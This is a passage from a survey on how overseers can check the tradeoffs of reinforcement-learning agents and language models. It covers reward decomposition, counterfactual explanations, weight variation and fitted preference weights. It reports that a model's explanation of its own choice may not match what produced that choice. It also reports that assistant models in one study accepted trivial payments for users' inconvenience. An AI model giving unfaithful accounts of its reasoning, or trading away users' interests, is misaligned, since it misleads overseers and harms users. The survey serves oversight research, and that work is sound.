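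Decomposition can reveal such surprises. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. The reward included a large penalty for crashing and several small rewards for things such as slowing down and approaching the pad. Designers add these "shaping" rewards to guide learning. Two of the three training methods produced agents that landed safely. Near the ground, where avoiding a crash should matter most, these agents' short explanations consisted mostly of shaping rewards for speed and distance from the pad. The crash penalty had hardly any effect on their decisions. An overseer would want to know that the agents were mostly following the shaping rewards, because doing so might not always lead to a safe landing.

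### When the parts describe different futures

Septon and colleagues say that reward decomposition faithfully represents the agent's decision model, whereas methods that analyse an agent after training may not. The claim has merit, because the agent chooses the action whose parts add up to the highest total. But an overseer also reads the parts as forecasts of what will happen, and whether that reading is correct depends on how the agent learned them.

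An agent learns its forecasts by repeated small corrections. It takes action a in state s, receives reward r_c for objective c, and arrives in a new state s′. It then moves its forecast for that objective a little towards

r_c + γ·Q_c(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount on later rewards and a′ is the action that the update assumes will come next. In the basic version of van Seijen and colleagues' method, known as HRA, a′ is whichever action is best for objective c alone. Each part therefore develops as though its own objective will control the agent from the next step on.

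In another invented example, the robot stands at a fork carrying two parcels, one for the left corridor and one for the right. Each parcel is worth 10 points, but the robot's shift ends after one delivery. Each parcel's forecast assumes that the robot will take the corridor for that parcel, so the two forecasts add up to 20 points even though the robot can earn only 10.

The robot may also wait at the fork. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 one step later is worth 9 now. The table compares the HRA forecasts with correct ones for a robot that goes left when the two directions tie.

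| Action | HRA: left parcel | HRA: right parcel | HRA: total | Correct: left parcel | Correct: right parcel | Correct: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go right | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Under HRA, waiting has the highest total, so the robot waits. It repeats the same calculation at every step, so it never delivers anything. If the overseer asks why it waited instead of going left, the reward difference explanation is −1 for the left parcel and +9 for the right. These numbers did decide the choice, but they make waiting look like a sensible sacrifice even though the robot will never receive the 9 points.

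*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of standstill an attractor. It arises because HRA finds the best value for each part and then adds these values up, when it should add the parts up for each action and then find the best total. The first result is never lower than the second, and is higher whenever the parts favour different actions. In a simplified Pac-Man game with γ at 0.9, an agent trained this way went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 fixed this and gave nearly optimal play. However, a low γ makes an agent ignore distant rewards, and adding random noise to the rewards hurt performance.

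Juozapaitis and colleagues found the same fault in a small grid world containing gold, cliffs and a treasure that ends the game. Their HRA agent reached the square directly below the treasure and then kept walking into a wall until time ran out. According to its forecasts, it could still collect both the treasure and the gold after bumping into the wall, while stepping up to the treasure would end the game without the gold. Because the grid was small, they could calculate the correct value of every part for the agent's actual policy. HRA's forecasts remained far from these values, while those of the two other methods they tested came close.

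### Updating every part on the same action

The remedy is to find the action with the highest total in the new state and use it to update every part, so that all the forecasts describe the same future. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this rule decomposed reward Q-learning. They prove that each part converges to its correct value under the best overall policy if the agent stores its forecasts in a table and keeps trying every action in every state.

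Laroche and colleagues give a short proof that the rule leads to the best policy. If every part uses the same next action, the parts' updates add up to the ordinary update for an agent with a single combined reward, and that update has only one solution. The proof requires each part to receive the whole state. Designers often give a part only the information that concerns it, such as the robot's position and a single parcel, because this speeds up learning. The part must then predict what the whole agent will do, and the guarantee no longer applies.

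Two other rules keep the parts consistent with each other but may describe the wrong agent. Russell and Zimdars used Sarsa, which updates every part using the action the agent actually takes next. During training, an agent takes some actions at random to explore, so the forecasts include the results of those actions. A robot that wandered into corridors while learning would keep forecasting collisions that it no longer causes. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that exploring less would not solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate forecasts for actions the agent normally rejects, and the agent must try those actions to learn what they lead to.

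For Ms. Pac-Man, van Seijen and colleagues used forecasts for a player that moves at random. These add up correctly, but they exaggerate danger, since a random player often walks into ghosts. As the agent learned more, it became so cautious that it had trouble finishing levels, until the designers rescaled its forecasts. An overseer who saw a delivery robot behave like this would probably blame too high a weight on collisions, but the weight could be right and the fault could lie in forecasts that assume the robot drives at random.

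The rules used in the work discussed so far are as follows.

| Work | Next action assumed in the update | Whose future the parts describe |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Zimdars | The one the agent takes, including random exploration | The agent in training |
| van Seijen and colleagues, basic HRA | The best one for each part | A different agent for each part |
| van Seijen and colleagues, Ms. Pac-Man | A random one | An agent that acts at random |
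| Juozapaitis and colleagues, proposed method | The best one for the total | The trained agent |
| MacGlashan and colleagues | One drawn from the agent's current policy | The current agent |
| Septon and colleagues | The best one for each part | A different agent for each part |
| Lu and colleagues | The best one for the total | The trained agent |

Septon and colleagues' place in the table weakens their claim about faithfulness. They checked that splitting the reward had not harmed learning in their driving simulation, but an agent can drive well even if the parts of its expected reward are inaccurate forecasts. The error may be small when the parts mostly favor the same next action, but an overseer cannot tell from the bars how much they conflict.

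Some errors are visible even when the correct values are unknown. In the spacecraft experiment, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that HRA gave large positive forecasts for penalties, which can only be negative, such as the one for high speed. A single combined forecast would have hidden the wrong sign. They traced the fault to the program that adjusts the neural network, which produced small positive values early in training. Later updates then increased them.

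### What the designers decide in advance

Designers normally have to choose the parts before training starts. As van Seijen and colleagues note, a reward can be divided in infinitely many ways. The division need not affect what the agent does, but it can change the explanation.

Suppose the delivery robot's designers had split collisions into three kinds, dividing route A's advantage of 8 into 3.5 for people, 2.5 for furniture and 2 for walls. Intrusions, at 4, would be the largest advantage. The short explanation would list intrusions first and collisions with people second, since together they exceed 6. The robot and its choice would be the same, but the overseer would wrongly think that avoiding intrusions mattered most.

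Parts can also overlap. A shorter route usually saves both minutes and battery, so the two bars tend to move together, and an overseer may count one benefit twice. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) observes that existing methods either needed prior knowledge to split a reward or split it automatically but performed somewhat worse. It describes an earlier test for automatic splits, which treats a split as meaningful if an agent can obtain each part independently of the others. Splitting reward into minutes and battery would do badly on this test. They are still separate concerns for an overseer who has to pay for new batteries, so a split that passes the test isn't necessarily the one an overseer needs.

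The designers also choose the names of the parts, and the agent doesn't use these names. A bar labelled "collisions" might show how often the bumper sensor fires, which would leave out a trolley that the robot clips with its side. Watching the robot's choices would not reveal the wrong label, because renaming a part doesn't change how the robot behaves, so the overseer has to find out which event triggers the reward.

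An objective that the reward omits, such as use of the lift, has no bar. The four bars still add up to exactly +6, which may look reassuring. MacGlashan and colleagues' unweighted forecasts offer a partial remedy. Designers could add lift use as a part with a weight of zero, but only if they think of it. The robot would then forecast how much each route uses the lift without changing its behaviour.

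### Forecasting features instead of rewards

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) splits the forecast by human-chosen features of the future. For the delivery robot, these might include metres travelled in public corridors or the number of stops for passers-by. The agent forecasts each feature for each action, and a neural network learns to combine the forecasts into a Q-value. The overseer can then see that one route involves more stops than another, even if the reward has no separate entry for stops.

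The disadvantage is that the network has no fixed weights to inspect, so three stops might count for more than three times as much as one. To find each feature's contribution, the method moves gradually from the foil's forecasts to the chosen action's and adds up the feature's effect on the score along the way. Ordinary reward decomposition requires only a subtraction, which leaves less room for dispute about each part's contribution.

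Forecasts of features or rewards, like the comparisons between whole plans, leave out causes, such as the boxes in route B's corridor. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the agent also learn which aspects of its surroundings determine each part of the reward.

### Decomposition on robots

Many robots choose continuous quantities, such as how much force to apply at a joint, instead of picking from a short list of actions. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted decomposition to soft actor-critic, a standard method for such robots. Their first version performed clearly worse than the original method across a set of benchmark tasks, because learning many forecasts is harder than learning one.

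One cause resembled the fault in HRA. Soft actor-critic keeps two forecasting networks and uses the lower forecast to avoid overestimating reward. The first version took the lower value for each part separately, which mixed parts from different networks and made the total too low. MacGlashan and colleagues instead took every part from the network with the lower total. They also adjusted the training so that the part learning worst would improve the most. With both changes, the decomposed agent slightly outperformed the original overall.

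In Lu and colleagues' simulation, a robot arm earns separate rewards for an object's colour and for its being a cube instead of a bowl. The arm succeeded about 91% of the time with decomposed rewards, compared with 88% with ordinary training. They then gave the robot's reward forecasts to ChatGPT and let users ask it questions. In a sample dialogue, the robot has chosen a blue cube over a red one, and ChatGPT answers that the blue cube has the better colour value, although the red one has the higher shape value. This matches the forecasts, but both objects are cubes and earn the same reward for shape. The difference in shape value came from the robot's forecasts, and ChatGPT's answer gives a user no reason to question it.

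The weights may also change while a robot learns. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a system that learns a separate forecast for each part of the reward and uses a language model to help schedule how much each part counts during training. An overseer would need a record of those changes, since the original weights would not fully describe how the robot learned.

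### Splits written by a language model

Many trained agents have only a single combined reward, and retraining one with separate parts could change how it behaves. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the reward after training. The system gives the code that calculates the reward to the language model GPT-4.1, which rewrites it to return a named number for each objective. The system then runs the trained agent in a simulator, charts each part of the reward over time, and has the language model explain the chart.

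All the parts describe the same future here, because the simulated agent follows its actual policy. But they aren't the estimates the agent used to choose. In the earlier example, the robot's old map predicts 0.5 collisions on route B, when the true figure is 0.15. An up-to-date simulator would give differences of −5 for minutes, +1 for collisions, +4 for intrusions and −1 for battery, a total of −1. The overseer would learn that A was the wrong choice even by the robot's own weights, which is good evidence of a bad forecast, but couldn't tell from the chart that the robot had expected many more collisions on B.

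Kim and colleagues tested the system on a controller that uses two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at target levels. The reward penalises each tank's squared distance from its target, with equal weights, and includes a small penalty for abrupt changes to the pumps. When a user asked what the agent was trying to achieve at one moment, the system replied that it was prioritising the second tank and sacrificing some control effort. The second tank had the larger penalty at that moment because its level was far from the target, but an overseer might wrongly conclude from the reply that the agent weighs that tank more heavily.

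The system chose the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions, but Kim and colleagues did not measure how often it split a reward correctly. The published instructions for the language model that checks the system's work cover only alternative policies, not the split. The tank reward was also easy to split because its formula already has three separate terms. A program could check that the parts add up to the original reward at every step, but the sum would still be correct if the language model had swapped the names of the two tanks.

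## Showing what would have happened otherwise

Reward decomposition gives the overseer numbers for a rejected option, but doesn't show what that option would have led to. Counterfactual explanations can, and they can also answer two other questions. For the delivery robot, which took route A, an overseer may ask:

- What would have followed from taking route B?
- What situation would have made the robot take B?
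- What weights would have made it take B?

Each answer helps with a different problem. Seeing the consequences of B helps the overseer judge whether the sacrifice was worthwhile. Knowing which situation would have changed the choice can reveal a bad forecast. For example, if the robot would have chosen B if the corridor had been empty, and the corridor was in fact empty, its map is probably out of date. Varying the weights can show that the agent has its priorities wrong.

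### Playing out the other action

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) present COViz, a method that shows two possible futures side by side. Their agents drive a car on a simulated motorway. They earn rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and lose points for crashing. COViz follows these steps:

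1. Run the agent in the simulator and, at each step, find its best and second-best actions.
2. Force the second-best action, then let the agent follow its usual policy. Record the next seven states.
3. Return the simulator to the moment of choice and continue with the best action.
4. Show both futures in one video, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have been.

Seven steps is a compromise. A shorter recording leaves the futures too little time to diverge, while a longer one increasingly reflects later decisions.

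An overseer cannot watch every moment of 200 simulated runs, so COViz ranks them. It uses the value of a state, V, which is the return the agent expects from that state onwards:

importance = |V(state reached after the chosen action) − V(state reached after the forced action)|

COViz compares the states at the end of the two recordings and shows the four highest-ranked moments. People identified the agents' priorities better from these videos combined with reward decomposition than from either alone.

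The ranking uses the agent's own forecasts and weights, so it can hide the moments an overseer most needs to see. If the delivery robot's collision weight were 5, routes A and B would tie, and the choice between them would rank near the bottom even though they differ by 0.4 expected collisions. An overseer looking for misprioritisation would do better to rank moments by each objective separately.

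Like the choice of foil, the choice of examples can make an agent look better than it is. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) compared two ways of choosing which run of an agent to explain. Every alternative turned out worse than what the agent did when runs were chosen with the paper's preferred measure, but several turned out better with an older measure based on gaps between Q-values. The paper describes the older measure's explanations as confusing because they fail to show that the agent acted optimally. But an overseer checking for faults would want to see those better alternatives.

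### When the agent undoes the forced action

Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a single action may achieve little, because the agent can often reverse it. Suppose the delivery robot has to take one step towards B but can then turn round. Its policy brings it straight back to A, so the parcel arrives by A in both futures, a few seconds later in one of them, and the overseer learns nothing about B.

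Reward differences have the same weakness. If the detour adds 0.2 minutes, the Q-value of stepping towards B is −17.2, because Q-values are calculated as if the robot follows its usual policy afterwards. The earlier figure of −23 is correct only if the robot must continue along B once it starts.

When Amitai and colleagues selected moments with large gaps between Q-values, the agents had a strong incentive to return to their original path, so the two futures were almost identical. Ranking moments by the value of the final states helps, because a moment scores close to zero if the agent has recovered by then. They suggest that future versions force a sequence of actions instead of one.

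*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* had already proposed foils that last several steps. A user might ask why an agent went up and then right, instead of going right until it hit a wall and then up. The method gives the requested actions a bonus and adds it to the agent's Q-values:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q_agent(s, a) + Q_request(s, a)

Near the starting point, the bonus is large enough to override the agent's preference, but it fades with distance, so the simulated agent follows the user's route for a while before returning to its learned policy. For the delivery robot, the bonus would have to last until continuing along B was better than turning back. The method then lists the consequences that occur on only one of the two paths, in terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster".

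Other methods don't require the overseer to specify a route. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) searches for the best sequence that differs from the actual one in at most a set number of actions. Kim and colleagues' system, TalkToAgent, also accepts questions such as what would have happened if a controller had acted more cautiously. It answers by making the controller's actions change more gradually.

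### Finding a situation that would have changed the choice

A Pacman agent that takes a long way round to a pill may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to find the shorter path. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) can address this question with an altered picture of the game in which the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shorter path. The picture shows a counterfactual state, which is a state where the agent would act differently but which is otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) traces the idea to explanations of single decisions, such as telling a rejected loan applicant what to change.

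An overseer learns more from the smallest change that would make the robot take route B than from a larger one. If the counterfactual state removes every box from B, the robot would take B whatever its collision weight. A robot with collision weight w takes B if it expects fewer than 0.1 + 2/w collisions there, a limit of 0.2 for the robot's weight of 20 and 0.3 for an overseer's weight of 10. An overseer who would have accepted 0.25 collisions can therefore tell that the robot is too cautious.

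GANterfactual-RL sorts images of a game by the action the agent chooses in each. It then trains an image-translation network, similar to those that turn horses into zebras, to convert an image from one group into one that belongs in another. The training penalises unrealistic images and unnecessary changes. A second network estimates which action the agent would choose for each new image.

That estimate is often wrong. When Huber and colleagues showed the altered images to the agents, only 46% to 70% of the images produced the intended action, depending on the agent. The rate for the only earlier method of this kind was 17% to 28%. The images that failed are false explanations, because the change they show would not have led the agent to make the claimed choice. An overseer who can run the agent should test every image and discard those that fail.

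In the accompanying study, 81 people judged which objects mattered most to three Pacman agents with different rewards. Those who saw GANterfactual-RL's images judged an average of 1.65 of the three agents correctly, compared with 0.8 for those who saw no altered images. But they were no better at choosing which agent should play for points or for survival. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can earn more points by eating blue ghosts, though people often assume that surviving longer earns more.

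Altered images may also show situations that are impossible or that the agent could not easily reach. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) searches only the states an agent can reach from its current one. The search favours states that take few actions to reach and that are likely under the agent's policy. It also favours states in which the agent would probably still choose the desired action despite chance events along the way.

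In tests on a small grid game in which an agent has to shoot a dragon, every state that RACCER returned produced the intended action, compared with 58% for GANterfactual-RL. But RACCER found no state in about a quarter of cases, mostly because a well-trained agent would never take the requested action there. Its answers also describe what would have to happen next, which is less useful to an overseer judging a past decision.

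In a study with 121 participants, people predicted the agents' actions correctly 76% of the time with RACCER and 71% with GANterfactual-RL. The two agents made different tradeoffs: one walked around walls to keep costs down, and the other cut through them to save time. Participants could barely tell which agent favoured speed over cost. When asked which to use for a low-cost or a quick result, they chose correctly 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with GANterfactual-RL, while guessing would have scored 50%. The difference between the methods was not significant.

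### Showing what the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for showing users the surroundings in which an agent would have acted as they expected. A world model is a network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change when it acts. The user names the action the agent should have taken, and the world model predicts the state that would have followed. A second network, the reverse world model, then works backwards from that state to the one that should have come before. It learns this from the agent's training experience in reverse order. The published procedure does not run the agent in the generated state to confirm that it would take the action.

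The study used a game in which a robot makes coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers changed the surroundings and the robot failed. All 70 participants watched a video and saw four snapshots of each attempt. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the robot had expected. To identify the cause of the failure, participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

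| Change to the surroundings | Correct with generated images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| **All scenarios** | **65%** | **27%** |

All these differences were statistically significant. Participants who saw the generated images also reported more satisfaction and less mental effort, and took about as long as the others. They reported more trust in the agent too, even though they had watched it fail four times.

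These results apply to failures caused by unfamiliar surroundings. Singh and colleagues trained their agents to depend on a fixed layout so that any change would confuse them. The generated images showed participants the expected layout, which they could compare with the real one. Similar images could help an overseer discover that the delivery robot's map is out of date. They may be little help in finding misprioritisation, because an agent with the wrong weights can fail its overseer even in familiar surroundings.

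### Changing the weights

Most agents train with a single weighting of their objectives. Some instead receive the weights as an input and train on many combinations, so one agent can act on any of them. The overseer can then keep the situation the same, change the weights and see how the agent's choices change.

Rajapakse and colleagues tested such an agent in Swimmer, a simulation of a jointed robot that earns rewards for speed and for saving energy.

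| Weight on speed | Weight on energy saving | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 51 | 149 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 130 | 141 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 233 | 73 |

Raising the weight on speed from 0.25 to 0.5 more than doubles the speed return and reduces the energy saving by about 9 points. Raising it again to 0.75 reduces the saving by another 67 points. An overseer who cares about both objectives might accept the smaller sacrifice but refuse the larger one.

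Testing only a few weights can miss the point at which the agent's choice changes. Among the four routes compared earlier, the delivery robot chooses route A at any collision weight between 15 and 25. An overseer who tried weights of 16 and 24 would see the same route both times, even though lowering the weight to 14 would switch the robot to route D. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) note that small changes in weights can produce a very different best policy.

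If an agent was trained with only one set of weights, the overseer has to train other agents with different weights for comparison. *CRED* (2026) samples possible weights, trains a policy for each, and selects pairs of the resulting paths to show to a person. It does this to learn the person's own weights, but an overseer could use similar pairs to see what a different weight means in practice. Some differences in behaviour between the new agents and the original may come from chance in training rather than from the weights.

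### Tracing a tradeoff to pieces of behaviour

Varying the weights changes the balance between objectives, but doesn't identify which parts of the agent's behaviour produce that balance. TREX, the method that Rajapakse and colleagues developed, tries to find them by retraining:

1. Run the agent 25 times with one set of weights and cut the recordings into overlapping pieces of 20 steps.
2. Use a neural network to group similar pieces.
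3. Train a smaller agent to imitate all the recordings, then train further agents that each learn without one group.
4. Compare their returns on each objective. A group is important to the tradeoff if leaving it out raises one return and lowers the other.

One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that has to balance speed against energy use. With equal weights, leaving out a group of small, slow hops raised the speed return by 34% and lowered energy saving by 15%. Leaving out a group of longer, faster strides lowered speed by 29% and raised energy saving by 11%. The hops therefore save energy at the expense of speed. (The paper's discussion states the effect of removing the hops the other way round, but its results table and images support this reading.)

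In Ant, a four-legged robot earns rewards for distance in two directions. When the two rewards had equal weight, leaving out fast diagonal movement lowered both returns by 13% to 14%. This behaviour serves both objectives, so it doesn't sacrifice one for the other.

The results describe the imitators and may not always apply to the original agent. In Swimmer, with a weight of 0.25 on speed, the imitator that learned from every group had a speed return 36% higher than the original agent's. Leaving out any one group changed the return by at most 28%, so the error in imitation was larger than the effects TREX was measuring. With a weight of 0.75 on speed, leaving out any one group changed the returns by less than 5% in both HalfCheetah and Swimmer. This could mean that none of the groups matters much, or that the others make up for whichever is missing.

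Zhang and colleagues address both the amount of computation retraining requires and the problem of behaviours that can replace one another. They select many random subsets of the training material and estimate how well the agent would perform after training on each, without fully retraining it. They then fit a nonlinear model to these estimates to predict performance for any other subset. The model can detect pieces of training material that help only in combination, or that matter only when another piece is missing.

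The tests of the method mainly removed whole objectives or tasks instead of pieces of behaviour. The table shows how closely the method's ranking of the effects of these removals matched the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Benchmark | Best earlier method | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask Minigrid, a set of grid worlds | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Meta-World MT10, ten robot-arm tasks | 0.71 | 0.80 |
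| Synthetic tasks that help one another | 0.16 | 0.91 |

The improvement was largest where the researchers had built in interactions. The method predicts a single score averaged over many weightings, so it can show that some training material helps overall but not which objective that material makes worse. To see that, an overseer would need a separate prediction for each objective. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Rajapakse and colleagues tested whether their results help people judge an agent.

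### When the alternative is false

An alternative future is only as reliable as the simulator or model that produced it. If the simulator uses the delivery robot's old map, a video of route B will convincingly show the robot bumping into boxes that are no longer there.

COViz avoids this problem in its tests because its agent operates entirely within a simulated motorway, which the program can return to any earlier moment, and this is impossible with a real building. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments, such as grid worlds and Atari games.

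Learned world models are least reliable where they have little data. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained one on video from 200 simulated tasks. Its errors were concentrated in situations and actions that were rare in the data. This is a particular problem for counterfactual explanations, because an action the agent rejects may be one it has rarely tried. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses the term "counterfactual hallucination" for a predicted future that is coherent but causally wrong.

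Hansen and Wang describe one type of error in which the model largely ignores the agent's action and predicts much the same future whatever the agent does. An overseer would wrongly conclude that the sacrifice made no difference. One warning sign they found is disagreement among repeated predictions from the same starting point, which means the model is more likely to be wrong. This check might not catch the old map, though, because a model can make consistent predictions from outdated information.

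Chance can also make a comparison misleading. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that two plausible futures don't isolate the effect of a decision if hidden circumstances differ between them. If the video of route A includes a crowd and the video of route B does not, the overseer may blame the route for a delay that the crowd caused.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what happened cannot, without further assumptions, determine what another action would have led to on the same occasion. Suppose routes A and B each take between 5 and 15 minutes, depending on where people are, and the robot took A today in 14 minutes. B would also have taken 14 minutes if crowds slow both routes equally, but 6 if a crowd on A leaves B empty. The robot takes only one route at a time, so its records could look identical in both cases.

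The paper offers a partial solution for cases in which the action and the disturbance act separately:

estimated outcome = actual outcome + (predicted outcome of the alternative − predicted outcome of the actual choice)

Suppose the robot expected 10 minutes for A and 5 for B, but A took 13 because the floor was wet. The estimate for B is 13 + 5 − 10 = 8 minutes. This is correct if a wet floor adds three minutes to either route. If a wet floor instead makes every trip 30% longer, B would have taken 6.5 minutes.

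In four simulated environments, the models explained 38–46% of the variation in counterfactual outcomes without this correction and 86–96% with it. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea in training, comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same chance events. An overseer could use such estimates to tell a bad decision from bad luck. However, the correction can fail when objects suddenly come into contact, so it is a poor way to estimate whether the robot would have hit a box on route B.

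## How well language models report their own tradeoffs

The explanations described so far use numbers that already exist when the overseer asks, such as a planner's weights or a learned forecast for each objective. A language model has no such numbers to display. Suppose a language model picks the delivery robot's routes and, given a description of routes A and B, outputs "A". Something in its billions of parameters makes it favour safety over speed, but nobody can identify one of them as the weight on collisions. If the overseer asks why it chose A, the model generates a reason one word at a time, like any other text, and that reason need not match whatever produced the choice.

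Reward differences are the numbers the agent used to choose, but a model's explanation of its own choice may not reflect how it chose, so the overseer has to check it against the model's choices. If the model again says it prefers route A because A disturbs fewer people, the overseer can run two tests. The first describes route B with one intrusion instead of three and asks the model to choose again. The second restores the three intrusions, cuts B's expected collisions from 0.5 to 0.1, and asks again. If the model stays with A in the first test but switches to B in the second, collisions mattered more than its stated reason suggests.

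### Fitting weights to many choices

Changing one detail tests one reason. To estimate all the weights at once, researchers offer a model many pairs of options, vary their attributes, and look for the weights that best predict its picks. The usual tool, which Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, also used, is logistic regression. For two options a and b, it assumes that

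P(model picks a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

D = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the values of options a and b on the first attribute, w₁ is the weight on that attribute, and D is option a's total score minus option b's. When D is zero, the model is equally likely to pick either option.

Suppose a model that books travel has fitted weights of −0.02 per euro and −0.5 per hour. Dividing the second by the first gives its tradeoff, €25 for an hour. If one flight costs €100 more than another and takes an hour less, D is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, and the model has an 18% chance of picking the more expensive flight. If both weights were twice as large, an hour would still be worth €25, but the chance would fall to 5%. The ratio between the weights therefore describes the model's priorities, and larger weights with the same ratio mean that it acts on those priorities more consistently.

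The robot's choice of A over B showed only that its collision weight was above 5. A language model can answer thousands of hypothetical questions, so the estimate can be much more precise, but it still depends on the questions. If every faster flight in the test also has fewer stops, the answers cannot show whether the model cares about time or about stops. An attribute that never varies gets no weight, so a test that leaves out cancellation terms misses their influence, just as a reward that leaves out the lift misses the lift's. The formula also assumes that each extra hour counts the same, although the tenth hour of a journey may be worse than the second.

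### The price of a user's inconvenience

When one side of a tradeoff is money, an overseer can express a model's priorities as prices. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models to act as a user's assistant and accept or decline offers on the user's behalf. In one scenario, the user had just arrived for an appointment and could earn a refund by waiting. The others involved walking to a different address, waiting hungry for a late food delivery, and taking a painful but harmless electric shock.

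For each inconvenience, the researchers varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps and put every offer to the model five times. They fitted a logistic curve to the answers and defined the model's price as the payment it had a 50% chance of accepting.

| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | Food 60 minutes late | Shock at half of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
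| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

There is no correct price for an hour of somebody's time, but an overseer can compare these figures with what the user would want. Few users would let an assistant trade an hour of their day for 20 cents. The models also differed in which inconvenience they priced higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet priced the wait at more than twice the shock, while GPT-4o priced the shock at 28 times the wait.

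Small changes to the wording had large effects on the prices. Llama's price for the hour's wait was €0.96 in English and more than €1,000 in Chinese. Writing the request in the first person, as if the user were asking directly, cut GPT-4o's price from €5.32 to €2.49 but raised DeepSeek's from €1.82 to €4.41. When Cedro and colleagues asked for reasoning before the answer, Mixtral's price dropped from €7.95 to €0.55. An overseer who asks a model to explain itself before it decides may therefore change the decision.

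Some of the models' answers don't fit any set of weights. Most of the models turned down or undervalued free money in at least one scenario, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, they often replied that the offer looked suspicious. A few tended to refuse round sums such as €10 or €100 but accepted nearby ones. All six models are now old, so their prices are out of date, but an overseer could run the same test on a current model in a few minutes.

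### Values in the abstract and in a conflict

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) checked whether the values models say they hold match what the models do when values conflict. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

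First, each model answered a standard 40-item questionnaire that describes people with different values, such as someone who wants everyone to have equal opportunities. The models then answered questions based on 36 scenarios in which values conflict. For example, a government might propose total surveillance to prevent terrorism, which would increase security but limit self-direction. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 6 for how closely it matched each value. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each model's average score so that the results show its relative priorities, not a tendency to score high on every value.

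| Value | Average shift from questionnaire to conflicts | Models that shifted this way |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence (welfare of people close by) | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism (welfare of all people and nature) | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

An overseer relying on the questionnaire would expect these models to put more weight on everyone's welfare, and less on established customs, than they did in the conflict scenarios. Part of the difference may come from the format, since approving of a described person is a different task from advising on a dilemma. The scenarios also set each value only against its opposites, so universalism was tested against power and achievement but never against benevolence.

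The models' priorities also changed with their instructions. Zhang and colleagues asked them to argue for one side of a conflict or the other, for instance as a security official or a civil-rights activist. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the answers favoured the value most when the model was told to support it, less when it had no role, and least when it was told to oppose it. A user who assigns a role would want this, but weights fitted under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another. An overseer should test an agent with the instructions it will have in deployment.

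### Weighing honesty against kindness

Minutes and euros are easy to put into a formula because each option comes with its own figure. Conversation is harder, since the value of a remark depends on what the listener will make of it. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) borrowed a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech. A speaker has tasted a friend's cake, privately gives it between one and five stars, and picks one of eight remarks. The formula scores each remark as

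U = ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pre·U_pre

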